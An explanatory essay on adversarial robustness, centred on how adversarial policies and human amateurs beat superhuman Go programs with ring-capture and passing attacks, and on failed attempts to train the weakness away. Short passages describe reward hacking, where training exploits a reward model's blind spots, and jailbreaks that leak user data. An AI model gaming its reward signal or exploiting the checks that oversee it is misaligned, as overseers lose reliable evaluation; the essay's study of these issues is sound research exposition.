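# Will superhuman AI systems stay brittle and exploitable, and would that help or hinder safety?

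## What does it mean for a superhuman AI system to be brittle or exploitable?

An AI system is superhuman at a task when it outperforms the best people at it. The clearest examples come from board games such as Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to surround and capture the other's stones. The strongest Go programs, including KataGo, an open-source program first developed by the computer scientist David Wu, easily beat the best professionals. Yet an amateur who knows one particular trick can beat KataGo. The trick came to light in 2022, when researchers trained a second program solely to defeat KataGo. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* reported in July 2024 that this second program played Go so poorly that human amateurs could beat it, and that people could also work out its method and use it against KataGo themselves.

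KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacking program, but the attacking program beats KataGo. The four therefore can't be ranked in a single order of strength, and there is no simple yes-or-no answer to whether KataGo is better than people at Go. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who led the research on the attacks and runs the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI, said his team had started to say "typically superhuman".

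### Average case, worst case and exploitability

Wu's remark contrasts two quantities. Average-case performance is how well a system does over the situations it ordinarily meets. Let *p(s)* be how often a situation *s* comes up in ordinary use, and *f(s)* the score that the system can expect in it. Then

average-case performance = Σ *p(s)* · *f(s)*, summed over all situations.

Worst-case performance is how well the system does in the situations most damaging to it, including those that an opponent creates on purpose. If *R* is the set of situations that the opponent can bring about, then

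worst-case performance = the minimum of *f(s)* over all *s* in *R*.

Unlike the first formula, the second omits the frequency *p(s)*. Suppose a Go program wins 98% of ordinary games, but a peculiar pattern of stones arises once in 10,000 games, and from there the program wins only 5% of the time. Its average is 97.99%, practically indistinguishable from 98%, and a tester who played 1,000 ordinary games against it would have less than a 10% chance of seeing the pattern at all. The pattern's rarity does not protect the program against an opponent who can steer every game into it, and against such an opponent the program would win only 5% of games. Limiting *R* does protect the program. If the opponent can force the pattern in only half of the games, the program still wins 51.5% overall.

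Game theorists have a sharper notion for contests between two players in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has a value, which is the average result when both sides play perfectly. The exploitability of a way of playing is the amount by which an opponent who makes the best possible reply to it does better than that value. If *u(σ, τ)* is the expected score of a player who uses strategy *σ* against strategy *τ*, and *v* is the value of the game to that player, then

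exploitability of *σ* = *v* − the minimum of *u(σ, τ)* over all *τ*.

Take, for example, rock-paper-scissors with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. The value of the game is zero. Suppose ordinary opponents choose rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. One player picks each move with equal probability, and another always plays paper.

| Way of playing | Average score against ordinary opponents | Worst case | Exploitability |
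|---|---|---|---|
| Each move one third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 | 1 |

A rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses paper gets better results against ordinary opponents, but loses every round to anyone who notices and switches to scissors. Good average performance is therefore no evidence of good worst-case performance, and here the same habit causes both the better results and the weakness.

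Nobody can compute the exploitability of a Go program, because nobody knows how to play perfectly on a full-size board. A successful attack gives only a lower limit. In the invented Go example, if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, draws are ignored, and the players draw lots for colour, then the value of the game is 0.5. The program averages 0.05 against the attacker, so its exploitability is at least 0.45.

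The strict definition is also too broad. A perfect Go player would presumably beat every human professional nearly every time, so by that definition professionals are highly exploitable as well. KataGo's weakness is different because such a bad player can take advantage of it. In practice, then, a system is exploitable if an opponent can find and trigger its weak points with an acceptable amount of effort and resources. How much exploitability is tolerable depends on the stakes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, sets a deliberately low bar. It considers the problem solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. By that standard, a trick that permanently won the attacker 10% more resources in a trade would be tolerable.

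### Error, unevenness and attack

A blind spot is a kind of situation in which a system performs far below its normal level, usually without detecting that it is failing. A system is brittle if small or unusual changes in its situation can put it in a blind spot. Robustness, the opposite of brittleness, is how well a system's performance holds up in unusual or hostile situations.

*Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, recounts a case from 2018. A neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many internal connections, had learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant very accurately. But it was more likely to label a lesion malignant when a ruler was in the picture, because rulers tended to lie beside the malignant lesions in its training photographs. Some of such a network's mistakes will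 be ordinary errors on hard pictures, which the accuracy score already reflects. The ruler flaw barely affects that score as long as new photographs resemble the old ones, but a clinic that put a ruler in every picture could expect a run of false alarms. This is brittleness, and it can cause failures without anyone intending them. The same flaw would be exploitable if somebody who wanted a false diagnosis laid a ruler next to a harmless mole.

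Jaggedness is a different property. A jagged system has a profile of abilities far more uneven than the human one, with some well above human level and others well below. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced the phrase "jagged intelligence" in a July 2024 post. *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, a note on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the idea to a 2023 paper, co-authored by Ethan Mollick, that described a "jagged technological frontier". In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out that people's abilities are uneven too, so they compare a model with the average of a human population. They count a model as smooth if it has the same strengths and weaknesses as that population, or if it is better or worse than people by the same amount at every task.

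Jaggedness, or uneven ability across tasks, is different from weakness to attack, and a system can have either without the other. A pocket calculator is very jagged, since it is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else, but an opponent can't trick it into giving a wrong sum. A chatbot could match the average adult in every school subject and still have safeguards that one odd string of words switches off. *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) combines the two properties in a single sentence, which describes language models as both a genius polymath and a confused schoolchild, moments away from falling for a jailbreak that leaks the user's data. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to do what its developers trained it not to do.) The polymath and schoolchild comparison describes jaggedness, while the jailbreak is an attack. The two are connected in practice, because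 an attacker can start by looking where a system's abilities are weak, but evidence about one is not by itself evidence about the other.

Jaggedness is uneven performance across tasks, but brittleness can show up within a single task. Researchers at Apple took simple word problems from a widely used mathematics test and added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The answer is still 190, because the kiwis' size doesn't affect the count. All the models they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals. The researchers added the remarks on purpose, but a careless textbook writer could have done the same by accident, so this kind of result falls somewhere between an ordinary failure and an attack.

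### The first adversarial inputs

Researchers found the hostile version of the problem in image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* credits the first description to Szegedy and colleagues in 2013. An attacker starts with a picture *x* that the classifier labels correctly and looks for a change *δ* to its pixels, smaller than some fixed limit, that makes the classifier give *x* + *δ* a different label. If the limit is low enough, a person can't see the difference. Random specks of the same size seldom change the label, so the attacker has to search, typically by calculating how the classifier's output responds to each pixel and adjusting all the pixels at once to push the output toward a wrong label. The result is an adversarial input, meaning an input built to make a system fail. Morris and colleagues quote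 the 2013 paper's description of these weaknesses as "intrinsic blind spots" in neural networks.

Average and worst-case performance also differ in image classifiers. In 2022, DensePure was the best method for proving that a classifier's answer would survive every change to a picture up to a given size. According to the FAR.AI essay, it correctly labelled 84% of unaltered pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The proportion it provably labelled correctly fell to 77.8% for very small changes and 54.6% for changes three times as large, which people still cannot see. So a system with one average accuracy has many worst-case accuracies, depending on how much an attacker can change the picture. Classifiers without this protection had reached 84% on unaltered pictures four years earlier. Researchers call this loss of ordinary performance in exchange for robustness the robustness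 tax.

A limit on pixel changes makes proofs easier, but real attackers don't have to obey it. They can rotate a picture, put a printed patch in the scene, or search through genuine photographs for one that happens to fool the classifier. In the earlier formula, *R* is large and nobody has a full list of what it contains. An opponent in a game has less freedom, because it can only make legal moves and cannot directly alter the other side's input. In that setting, researchers train adversarial policies, such as the one used against KataGo. An adversarial policy is a way of acting, fitted to one particular system, that wins by triggering that system's blind spots.

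### Two kinds of Swiss cheese

People who write about AI failures use the image of Swiss cheese for two different things. In *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, a February 2025 video lecture, Karpathy uses it for the competence of a single language model, which is excellent in most places and has holes in arbitrary ones. His example is that models able to solve olympiad mathematics would insist that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. As a possible explanation, he reports that researchers found the question set off internal activity associated with Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. The practical advice that goes with this use of the image is to check the model's work.

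The older use comes from the study of accidents. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) is about hospitals, but it also draws on nuclear power plants and air traffic control. Hazardous technologies have many layers of defence, which may be engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, or consist of people or procedures. Every layer has holes, which open, close and move about. A hole in one layer normally does no harm, because the next layer catches the problem. An accident happens when the holes in many layers line up for a moment. Here the cheese is a stack of safeguards, and the picture is partly reassuring because imperfect layers can add up to good protection.

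How well layered safeguards work depends on whether they fail independently. If three safeguards each miss one problem in a hundred, and they fail independently, all three miss the same problem once in a million cases. If they all miss the same problems, the rate is one in a hundred, and two of the safeguards add nothing. Shared failures are a concern for AI systems because attacks often transfer, meaning that an attack built for one system succeeds against another. The attack on KataGo also worked to some extent on two other Go programs.

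*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a 2005 paper, observes that Reason's model draws attention to randomness rather than to deliberate action. The one-in-a-million figure is an average over problems that arise by chance, but an opponent can probe each layer, find a route through all of them, and use that route every time until somebody closes it. Stacked safeguards still make an attack harder, sometimes much harder, but multiplying their failure rates no longer gives the chance that it succeeds.

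Reason also distinguishes the slips that people make on the spot from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers build into a system long before anything triggers them. A blind spot in a trained AI system closely resembles a latent condition. Reason was more hopeful about tackling latent conditions than slips, because an organisation can find and repair latent conditions before they contribute to an accident. Whether that holds for AI depends on how many blind spots there are, and on whether repairing one leaves others just as easy to find.

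### Who the opponent is, and whom the holes help

The two pictures overlap when a safeguard is itself an AI system with holes in its competence. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* distinguishes the main system, which acts in the world and that people want to make safe, from helper systems, which people use to train, judge or check it. A common helper is the reward model, which developers train to predict how much a human would approve of an answer. They then use its score to train the main system.

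The opponent of a helper such as a reward model can be the training process itself, which has no intentions. Training adjusts the main system in whatever direction raises the reward model's score, so it reinforces a change that exploits a blind spot in the reward model just as it would reinforce a real improvement. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score from the training signal without achieving what the signal was meant to reward. Training can therefore keep pushing the main system toward a blind spot that no human attacker ever looks for.

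One open question is whether these weaknesses will persist as AI systems grow more capable and move from board games to real-world tasks. Gleave told Scientific American that if researchers cannot remove them in a domain as simple as Go, he sees little chance of soon fixing similar ones in chatbots. His organisation's essay is more optimistic about the longer run, saying that systems that are both general and as capable as people might be naturally robust, even though neither generality nor superhuman skill has been enough on its own.

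Whether exploitable weaknesses help or harm safety depends partly on which system has them. A helper with blind spots may approve of a main system that it ought to reject, and a well-meaning assistant may end up working for whoever finds its weaknesses. But people might be able to use a dangerous system's weaknesses to test it, trip it up or stop it. If weaknesses mostly do harm, the obvious remedy is to make systems more robust, perhaps through adversarial training, in which developers train a system on attacks against it so that it learns to withstand them. The FAR.AI essay is more optimistic about fault-tolerant alignment, meaning ways of making AI safe that still work when some of the AI systems involved can be exploited.

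## How do amateurs beat superhuman Go programs, and can the weakness be trained away?

Amateurs beat KataGo by leading it to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding that ring from the outside. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances usually stays above 99% until the ring can no longer be saved, although someone who had played Go for only a few months might see the danger in time. In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training it on positions with such rings. That stopped the original attack, but researchers then trained new attacking programs that won with variations of it.

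### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses these outputs to look ahead. It follows a line of play until it reaches a position that it has not examined before, gets the network's estimate for that position, and then starts on another line. Each of these steps is a visit, and KataGo gets stronger the more visits it makes per move. When it is KataGo's turn in one of these lines, the search takes the move *c* with the highest score:

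score of *c* = *V(c)* + *α* · *P(c)* · √(*N* − 1) / (1 + *n(c)*)

*V(c)* is the average winning estimate over the positions examined after *c* so far, and *P(c)* is the probability the network gives to *c*. *N* is the number of visits to the current position, *n(c)* is the number of visits to *c*, and *α* is a constant. The second half of the formula steers the search toward moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. Both halves depend on the network, so if the network misjudges a type of position, the search will usually misjudge it too, unless it looks far enough ahead to reach the consequences.

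The network learns from games that KataGo plays against itself. Training adjusts it to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of each game. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from. DeepMind developed this method for its program AlphaZero, and other strong open-source Go programs use it too.

There was some reason to hope that self-play would remove exploitable weaknesses. If a trick is easy to find, it should turn up during training, and the network should learn to counter it. Theorists have also proved that certain idealised forms of self-play converge on an unexploitable strategy, but the proofs don't cover the approximate version that real programs use.

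### Training a program to beat one opponent

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested that hope on the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating in 2022. Gleave and others had shown in 2020 that one simulated robot could learn to make another fail in a physical contest. But the losing robots were well below human ability, so they might have been exploitable just because they weren't very good. KataGo was a much harder target because it was far better than any human and had trained entirely through competition.

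The researchers let their attacker show KataGo's network any position and see the output, but did not let it look at the network's internal settings. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this kind of access. KataGo stayed fixed throughout, so it could not learn from its defeats.

The attacker trained in much the same way as KataGo, with two changes. Its opponent was a frozen copy of KataGo rather than a copy of itself, and it learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. The researchers also altered the search. An ordinary search would use the attacker's network to predict KataGo's replies, and those predictions would be badly wrong. In the altered search, the attacker's network supplies the moves on the attacker's turns and KataGo's network supplies them on KataGo's turns. This inaccurately treats KataGo as if it did no searching of its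 own, but simulating its full search at every step would have taken far too much computation.

The attacker's network started from random settings, so it would have learned little from losing every game to KataGo at full strength. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against an early, much weaker version of KataGo, and moved it to a stronger version each time its win rate passed a threshold. Once it could beat the strongest network playing without search, they gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move in the longest training run.

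### Getting KataGo to pass too soon

The first successful attack exploited the way a Go game ends. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. The attacker took one corner, left the rest of the board to KataGo, and scattered a few stones in KataGo's area. KataGo then passed, the attacker passed too, and the attacker won on points. Under the scoring rules in use, an empty region that borders stones of both colours belongs to neither player, so the scattered stones kept most of KataGo's territory from counting. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed in 247 and lost all of those. After its final move, it predicted on average that it would win by 134.5 points, but it lost by about 86.

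This attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When KataGo used just 8 visits of search per move, the attacker's win rate fell to about 15%, and by 32 visits the attacker could no longer win.

Some Go players doubted that this was a real weakness. Human players agree on which stones are hopeless and remove them before scoring, and KataGo would have won under that custom. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play, and that KataGo had trained under the scoring rules they used at least as often as under any others.

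The researchers fixed this weakness by hand, adding a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 of its test games. But in rare positions passing is the only good move, and there the patched program loses stones that the original would have kept. The researchers trained another attacker that learned to set up those positions.

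### Capturing the ring

The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo, and it found a much more serious weakness. In Go, neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties.

In a typical game, the attacker builds a small, apparently doomed group inside an area that KataGo dominates. KataGo surrounds the group, joining its own stones into a loop. The attacker then spends a hundred moves or more surrounding the loop from outside. In one game that the researchers analysed in detail, KataGo could have saved its loop at any time before move 189 and won by a huge margin, but it played elsewhere. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning often collapses only one move before the capture.

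| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The attacker used only 600 visits per move in all of these games, and KataGo played without the passing patch. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays at the level of a weak professional without search and overtakes the best humans at around 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

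More search helps KataGo, but the attacker partly adapted to it. An expert player on the team picked ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win against an earlier version of the attacker. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. The fully trained attacker set its traps further ahead. When it beat KataGo at 10 million visits, the ring was on average 8.4 moves from capture at the point where KataGo missed its last chance to win, compared with 6.4 in the games at lower search. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with 1 million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

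Training the ring attacker took about 2,223 days of computing on a V100, a graphics chip common in AI research. According to the final version of the paper, that is 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Some shorter accounts report a 94% win rate for about 8%, but those figures come from an earlier stage of the same attacker's training. In later work the team raised its estimate of the computing power used to train KataGo, which lowers the attacker's share to 10%. The attack therefore takes much less computing power than building a Go program of KataGo's strength, but a casual opponent couldn't have stumbled on it. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

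The ring attacker plays Go badly. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. After more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, it ranked at about 17 kyu, which is novice level.

### Winning by hand, and against other programs

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the ring attack by studying the attacker's games. Without computer help, he then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on KGS, a version of KataGo set up by someone else. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would win practically every game against any opponent, human or machine. Pelrine later beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits per move.

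Pelrine is a strong amateur. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong that explains the attack, puts him at about the sixth amateur rank, roughly comparable to an international master in chess. Its author warns that most readers couldn't do the same. The trick lets an attacker win without being better than KataGo, but the attacker still has to secure enough of the board elsewhere for the captured ring to decide the game, and must finish the encirclement before KataGo happens to break out.

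People under the same post argued about whether a human had really beaten the program. One commenter objected that a computer had found the strategy, at considerable expense, and that humans had only carried it out. The post's author answered that chess players prepare with computers too, and nobody credits their wins to the computer. I think a later reply was better: a preparation team might well find a flaw in the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's play, but probably not one that a generally weak player could use against him repeatedly.

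Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both at settings that the researchers consider superhuman. It was handicapped in these games because its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than its actual opponent's. Members of the team noted in the forum discussion that a person who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would rank among the best 250 in the world, whereas this attacker loses to weak amateurs. Human players have since used the ring attack against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

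In concurrent work at DeepMind, Timbers and colleagues (2022) used a similar method against a copy of AlphaZero, training an attacker whose search also consulted the opponent's network. Wang and colleagues report that it won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. That opponent had never played a human, so its strength is uncertain. Comparisons through other programs put it anywhere from the world's top 300 to slightly above the best human. The DeepMind result therefore supports the claim that programs of this family are exploitable, but the games at millions of visits are much better evidence that the weakness persists at superhuman strength.

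### Why rings confuse the network

Wu gave his explanation in a comment on the LessWrong post. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in layers. In each layer, every point receives information only from the points immediately around it, so information about a distant stone has to travel one step at a time through dozens of layers.

One simple way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass counts from stone to stone. In a row of 20 stones, for example, each might touch one empty point that no other stone in the row touches. Each stone starts with a count of one for its own liberty and sends it to its neighbours. It adds whatever arrives from one side to its total and passes it on to the neighbour on the other side. After 19 layers, the counts from each end have reached the other, so every stone has the correct total of 20 and nothing more arrives.

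If the row is bent into a ring, the counts keep growing with every layer. After *k* layers each stone has received *k* liberties from each side, so its total is 1 + 2*k*. After 30 layers the total is 61, though the ring still has only 20 liberties. A group with 61 liberties would be in no danger. This simplified example shows why the method works for any group that branches like a tree and fails for a group that loops back on itself.

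To count a ring's liberties correctly, the network would have to keep track of which ones it had already counted. That is harder to learn, and Wu argued that KataGo's training put almost no pressure on the network to learn it. He estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. A notable case comes up in top professional play only once every few years and tends to make the Go news. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, are extremely common, but they cause no trouble because they fit within a few of the network's layers.

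*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* questioned whether this could be the whole story, because KataGo does solve other problems in which a group has liberties on its inside. Wu replied that this supported his explanation, because KataGo's misjudgement disappears if someone edits the position to break the ring but keeps the other important features. He was more than 70% confident that the combination of a convolutional network and scarce data was the main reason for the weakness, even if he had some of the details wrong.

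Wang and colleagues found some support for this inside the network. They compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, where only one of the pair had a complete ring. The network's activity differed most in a few channels of its 26th layer, and training on ring positions changed the activity in those same channels. This helps confirm that the ring itself matters, but it doesn't establish that the network is double-counting liberties.

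Wu's other evidence came from changing the training. In December 2022 he began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked ring positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. Within two months, KataGo's judgement of many such positions had changed dramatically and was still improving, though some kinds of ring were harder to learn than others. If so few added examples could make such a difference, ring positions must have been very rare in ordinary self-play.

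### Three attempts at a defence

Wu's seeded games are a form of adversarial training, and they worked well against the attacker that had prompted them. Before the change, that attacker won all 50 test games against a KataGo network using 200 visits. By May 2023 it won about 6% of games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 against KataGo with search. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 chip-days, it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but now built them along one side of the board instead of in a corner.

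A follow-up by much of the same team, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence over a longer period and added two of their own. They set out three standards for a robust Go program. It should not make game-losing blunders that a competent human would avoid. It should recover from its mistakes if it gets more time to search. And it should be expensive to attack, which they define as follows:

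robustness of *π* at level *p* = the least computing power needed to train an attacker that beats *π* in at least a fraction 1 − *p* of games,

where *π* is the program and the attacker may use no more computing power per move than *π* does. At the 50% level this can never exceed the cost of training *π* itself, since a second copy of *π* would win half the games. Nobody can calculate the true minimum, but each successful attack shows that it is no higher than what that attack cost.

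**Training on hand-constructed positions.** By December 2023, KataGo had been training on ring positions for a year. Tseng and colleagues trained two new attackers against it. One used rings again. The other got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, apparently so that it could take one back. The rules forbade the recapture because it would have recreated an earlier board position, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survived. KataGo's network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids, so it had the information it needed to avoid the mistake.

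In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to the training. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero. The researchers then trained the 2023 attacker further against the May 2024 network. After just 293 chip-days of extra training, it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits, this time with larger, elongated rings.

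**Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** Hand-picked positions only cover attacks that someone has already noticed, so Tseng and colleagues also trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play, to preserve its general skill. KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against each attacker it trained against, and it kept its defences against the earlier ones.

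The last attacker in the series nevertheless beat the final KataGo in 59% of games at 4,096 visits. Another attacker, trained without seeing any of the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the nine rounds did give KataGo some protection when it had time to search. They also seem to have weakened its ordinary play. At equal search, the undefended KataGo of 2022 beat the defended version in 66% of games, an example of the robustness tax.

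If convolution causes the weakness, a network without it might not be vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network in which information can pass directly between distant parts of the board, and trained it from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

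The original ring attacker, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. Wu had said in 2023 that he had no idea whether a transformer would turn out better or worse. The result doesn't refute his account of how KataGo's own network goes wrong, but it shows that the weakness doesn't require convolution. The scarcity of rings in training could explain the weakness in both kinds of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play more generally, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions that would expose a mistake both sides make. They allow that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, might still avoid the weakness.

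| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's wins | Attacker's training cost as share of program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 (gift attack) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (ring attack) | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

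An attacker trained with 9% of the compute used to train KataGo's May 2024 network won more than half of its games against that network, even when KataGo made 65,536 visits per move. The network's robustness at the 50% level is therefore at most 9% of its training compute. The transformer was a small project by KataGo's standards, and most of its attacker's compute went into earlier training against KataGo. Its defeat shows that it shares the weakness, but provides little evidence of how much compute someone would need to attack a transformer trained on KataGo's scale.

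### One bug or many?

When the ring attack became public, it was unclear how much it revealed about Go programs in general. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* outlined two possibilities. KataGo might have nearly the right concepts, with one or two bugs that some adversarial training would fix. Or it might have a huge number of small misjudgements, so that a new attacker could always find another. The article described the first possibility as not so bad and the second as very worrying.

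One commenter welcomed the episode because researchers had used AI to find an unknown weakness that developers could now remove, and the method would probably work elsewhere. The history of Go programs partly supports this view. They used to misread ladders, a chase across the board that beginners learn early, and to mishandle a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger. Wu largely fixed both problems in KataGo by giving the network the output of a separate ladder-reading routine and by adding many variations of the opening to its training.

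Another commenter expected the weakness to move around. If a network can't recognise rings in general, training it against an attacker that builds them in the top left corner teaches it to avoid rings there. The attacker then switches to the top right and wins again. The network learns to avoid rings in that corner but forgets about the first, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The network can't solve the problem by refusing to build rings anywhere, because nobody can win at Go that way.

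The later experiments come closer to the second commenter's prediction, except that after nine rounds KataGo could still beat all the earlier attackers, so the two sides weren't just repeating old attacks and defences. But KataGo failed to generalise. Nearly all of the successful new attacks captured a ring, and they differed mainly in the size and place of the ring and in the shape of the small group inside it. To a person these differences hardly matter, because the same defence of capturing the inner group before the attacker captures the ring works every time, but KataGo had to learn each variation more or less separately.

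A long series of patches has failed to remove the weakness to ring attacks, and there are other weaknesses too. The passing trick and the gift attack don't involve rings. Wang and colleagues also constructed a position by hand in which Black can force a win by following a simple rule, connecting two groups whenever White tries to separate them. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. That position is very unlikely to arise in a real game, and the gift attack became less effective as KataGo searched more, so neither is as serious as the ring attack.

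Patching has made attacks harder and might eventually make them impractical. Wang and colleagues thought this plausible in 2023. Extrapolating from their results, they guessed that their retrained attacker would need around 10,000 chip-days to win 90% of games against the May 2023 network. But a similar attacker later needed only 293 chip-days to win 75% of games against a more heavily trained network, which suggests caution about such forecasts. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the networks, win rates and some training settings differ, but a slow attack may only mean that the attacker is stuck on a poor strategy.

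Tseng and colleagues still think a fully robust Go program may be possible. Defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a program from all of them. The difficulty is finding enough attacks. In the nine-round experiment, the attacker used 18 times as much computing power as the defender. Faster ways of generating varied attacks would help, and so might training a program against a population of different opponents instead of a copy of itself.

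They also suggest letting the program learn while it is under attack. In all of these experiments the attacker could play millions of games against a KataGo that never changed, and Pelrine could use the same trick game after game. A human professional who lost a ring of stones that way would probably watch for it in the next game.

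## Why might a capable system have more blind spots in the real world than in Go?

The Go results matter outside Go because of an argument from an easier case to a harder one. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so a successful attack would suggest that many other systems have similar weaknesses. The argument runs as follows:

1. Go has fixed rules, exact scoring, unlimited practice and an opponent in every training game.
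2. Blind spots remained in Go programs anyway, even after training aimed at removing them.
3. The open world has vastly more kinds of situation than Go, gives sparse and delayed feedback, and keeps changing.
4. Training tends to remove a blind spot only if the system meets it often enough for the failures to affect its results.
5. A system trained for the open world should therefore have more blind spots than a Go program.

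Tseng and colleagues conclude that if researchers can't make strongly superhuman programs robust in a domain as self-contained as Go, doing so in open-ended applications will probably be even harder. Scientific American quoted another researcher, Huan Zhang, who thought the Go work left "a significant question mark" over how to build robust real-world agents that people can trust.

The conclusion is only about the number of blind spots. Opponents needed just one to beat KataGo, but a system with thousands could be safer than a system with one if opponents could rarely reach them or could do little damage there.

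### Was Go really an easy case?

Tseng and colleagues give several reasons why Go should have favoured robustness. The programs are far better than people. An opponent can only choose from a limited set of legal moves each turn. The aim of the game is to beat a hostile opponent, so a program shouldn't have to trade ordinary performance for robustness, as image classifiers seem to. And once the ring attack was public, developers knew what to defend against.

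An AI assistant that handles a company's correspondence is in a much worse position than a Go program. Anyone can send it any text. Its developers can quickly check whether it filed a letter correctly, but they may wait years to find out whether it agreed to a bad contract term. Laws, suppliers and software change in the meantime, so its past practice may not fit new cases.

Go could still be a misleading example, and Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Losing one group can decide a whole game. KataGo also learned from its own games, so its training included encirclement only as it occurs in Go. Human novices understand what it means to surround something before they learn Go, and a general system trained on a wide variety of human writing and pictures may have the same advantage. Although a wider domain contains more kinds of situations, it also gives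 a system more kinds of experience to draw on.

The training method, self-play, could also cause the weakness. The weakness doesn't depend on convolution, since the vision transformer also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues add that it misjudged rings even on an 11×11 board, which has a third as many points as a full one. One alternative to self-play is regret minimisation, which repeatedly shifts a strategy toward choices that would have done better in earlier play. A poker program trained this way has beaten professionals, and researchers have scaled a related approach to the board game Stratego, whose tree of possible games is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's. Beating professionals doesn't prove that a program is robust, as KataGo shows, but if attackers failed against these programs, the Go result would be much weaker evidence about AI in general.

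Self-play can't be the whole explanation for blind spots, because image classifiers, which learn from labelled photographs, have them too. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, a theoretical paper from 2026, describes this weakness in convolutional networks.

### The arithmetic of rare situations

A rare flaw barely lowers average-case performance, so training does little to remove it. Suppose a Go program wins half its games against equally strong opponents, except that it always loses when a certain pattern appears, which happens in one game in 1,000. Its ordinary win rate is 49.95% instead of 50%. A developer comparing win counts would need about eight million games from the flawed program, and as many from a repaired one, to distinguish the difference clearly from luck. But if an opponent can force the pattern in 95% of games, the program wins only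 2.5% of the time.

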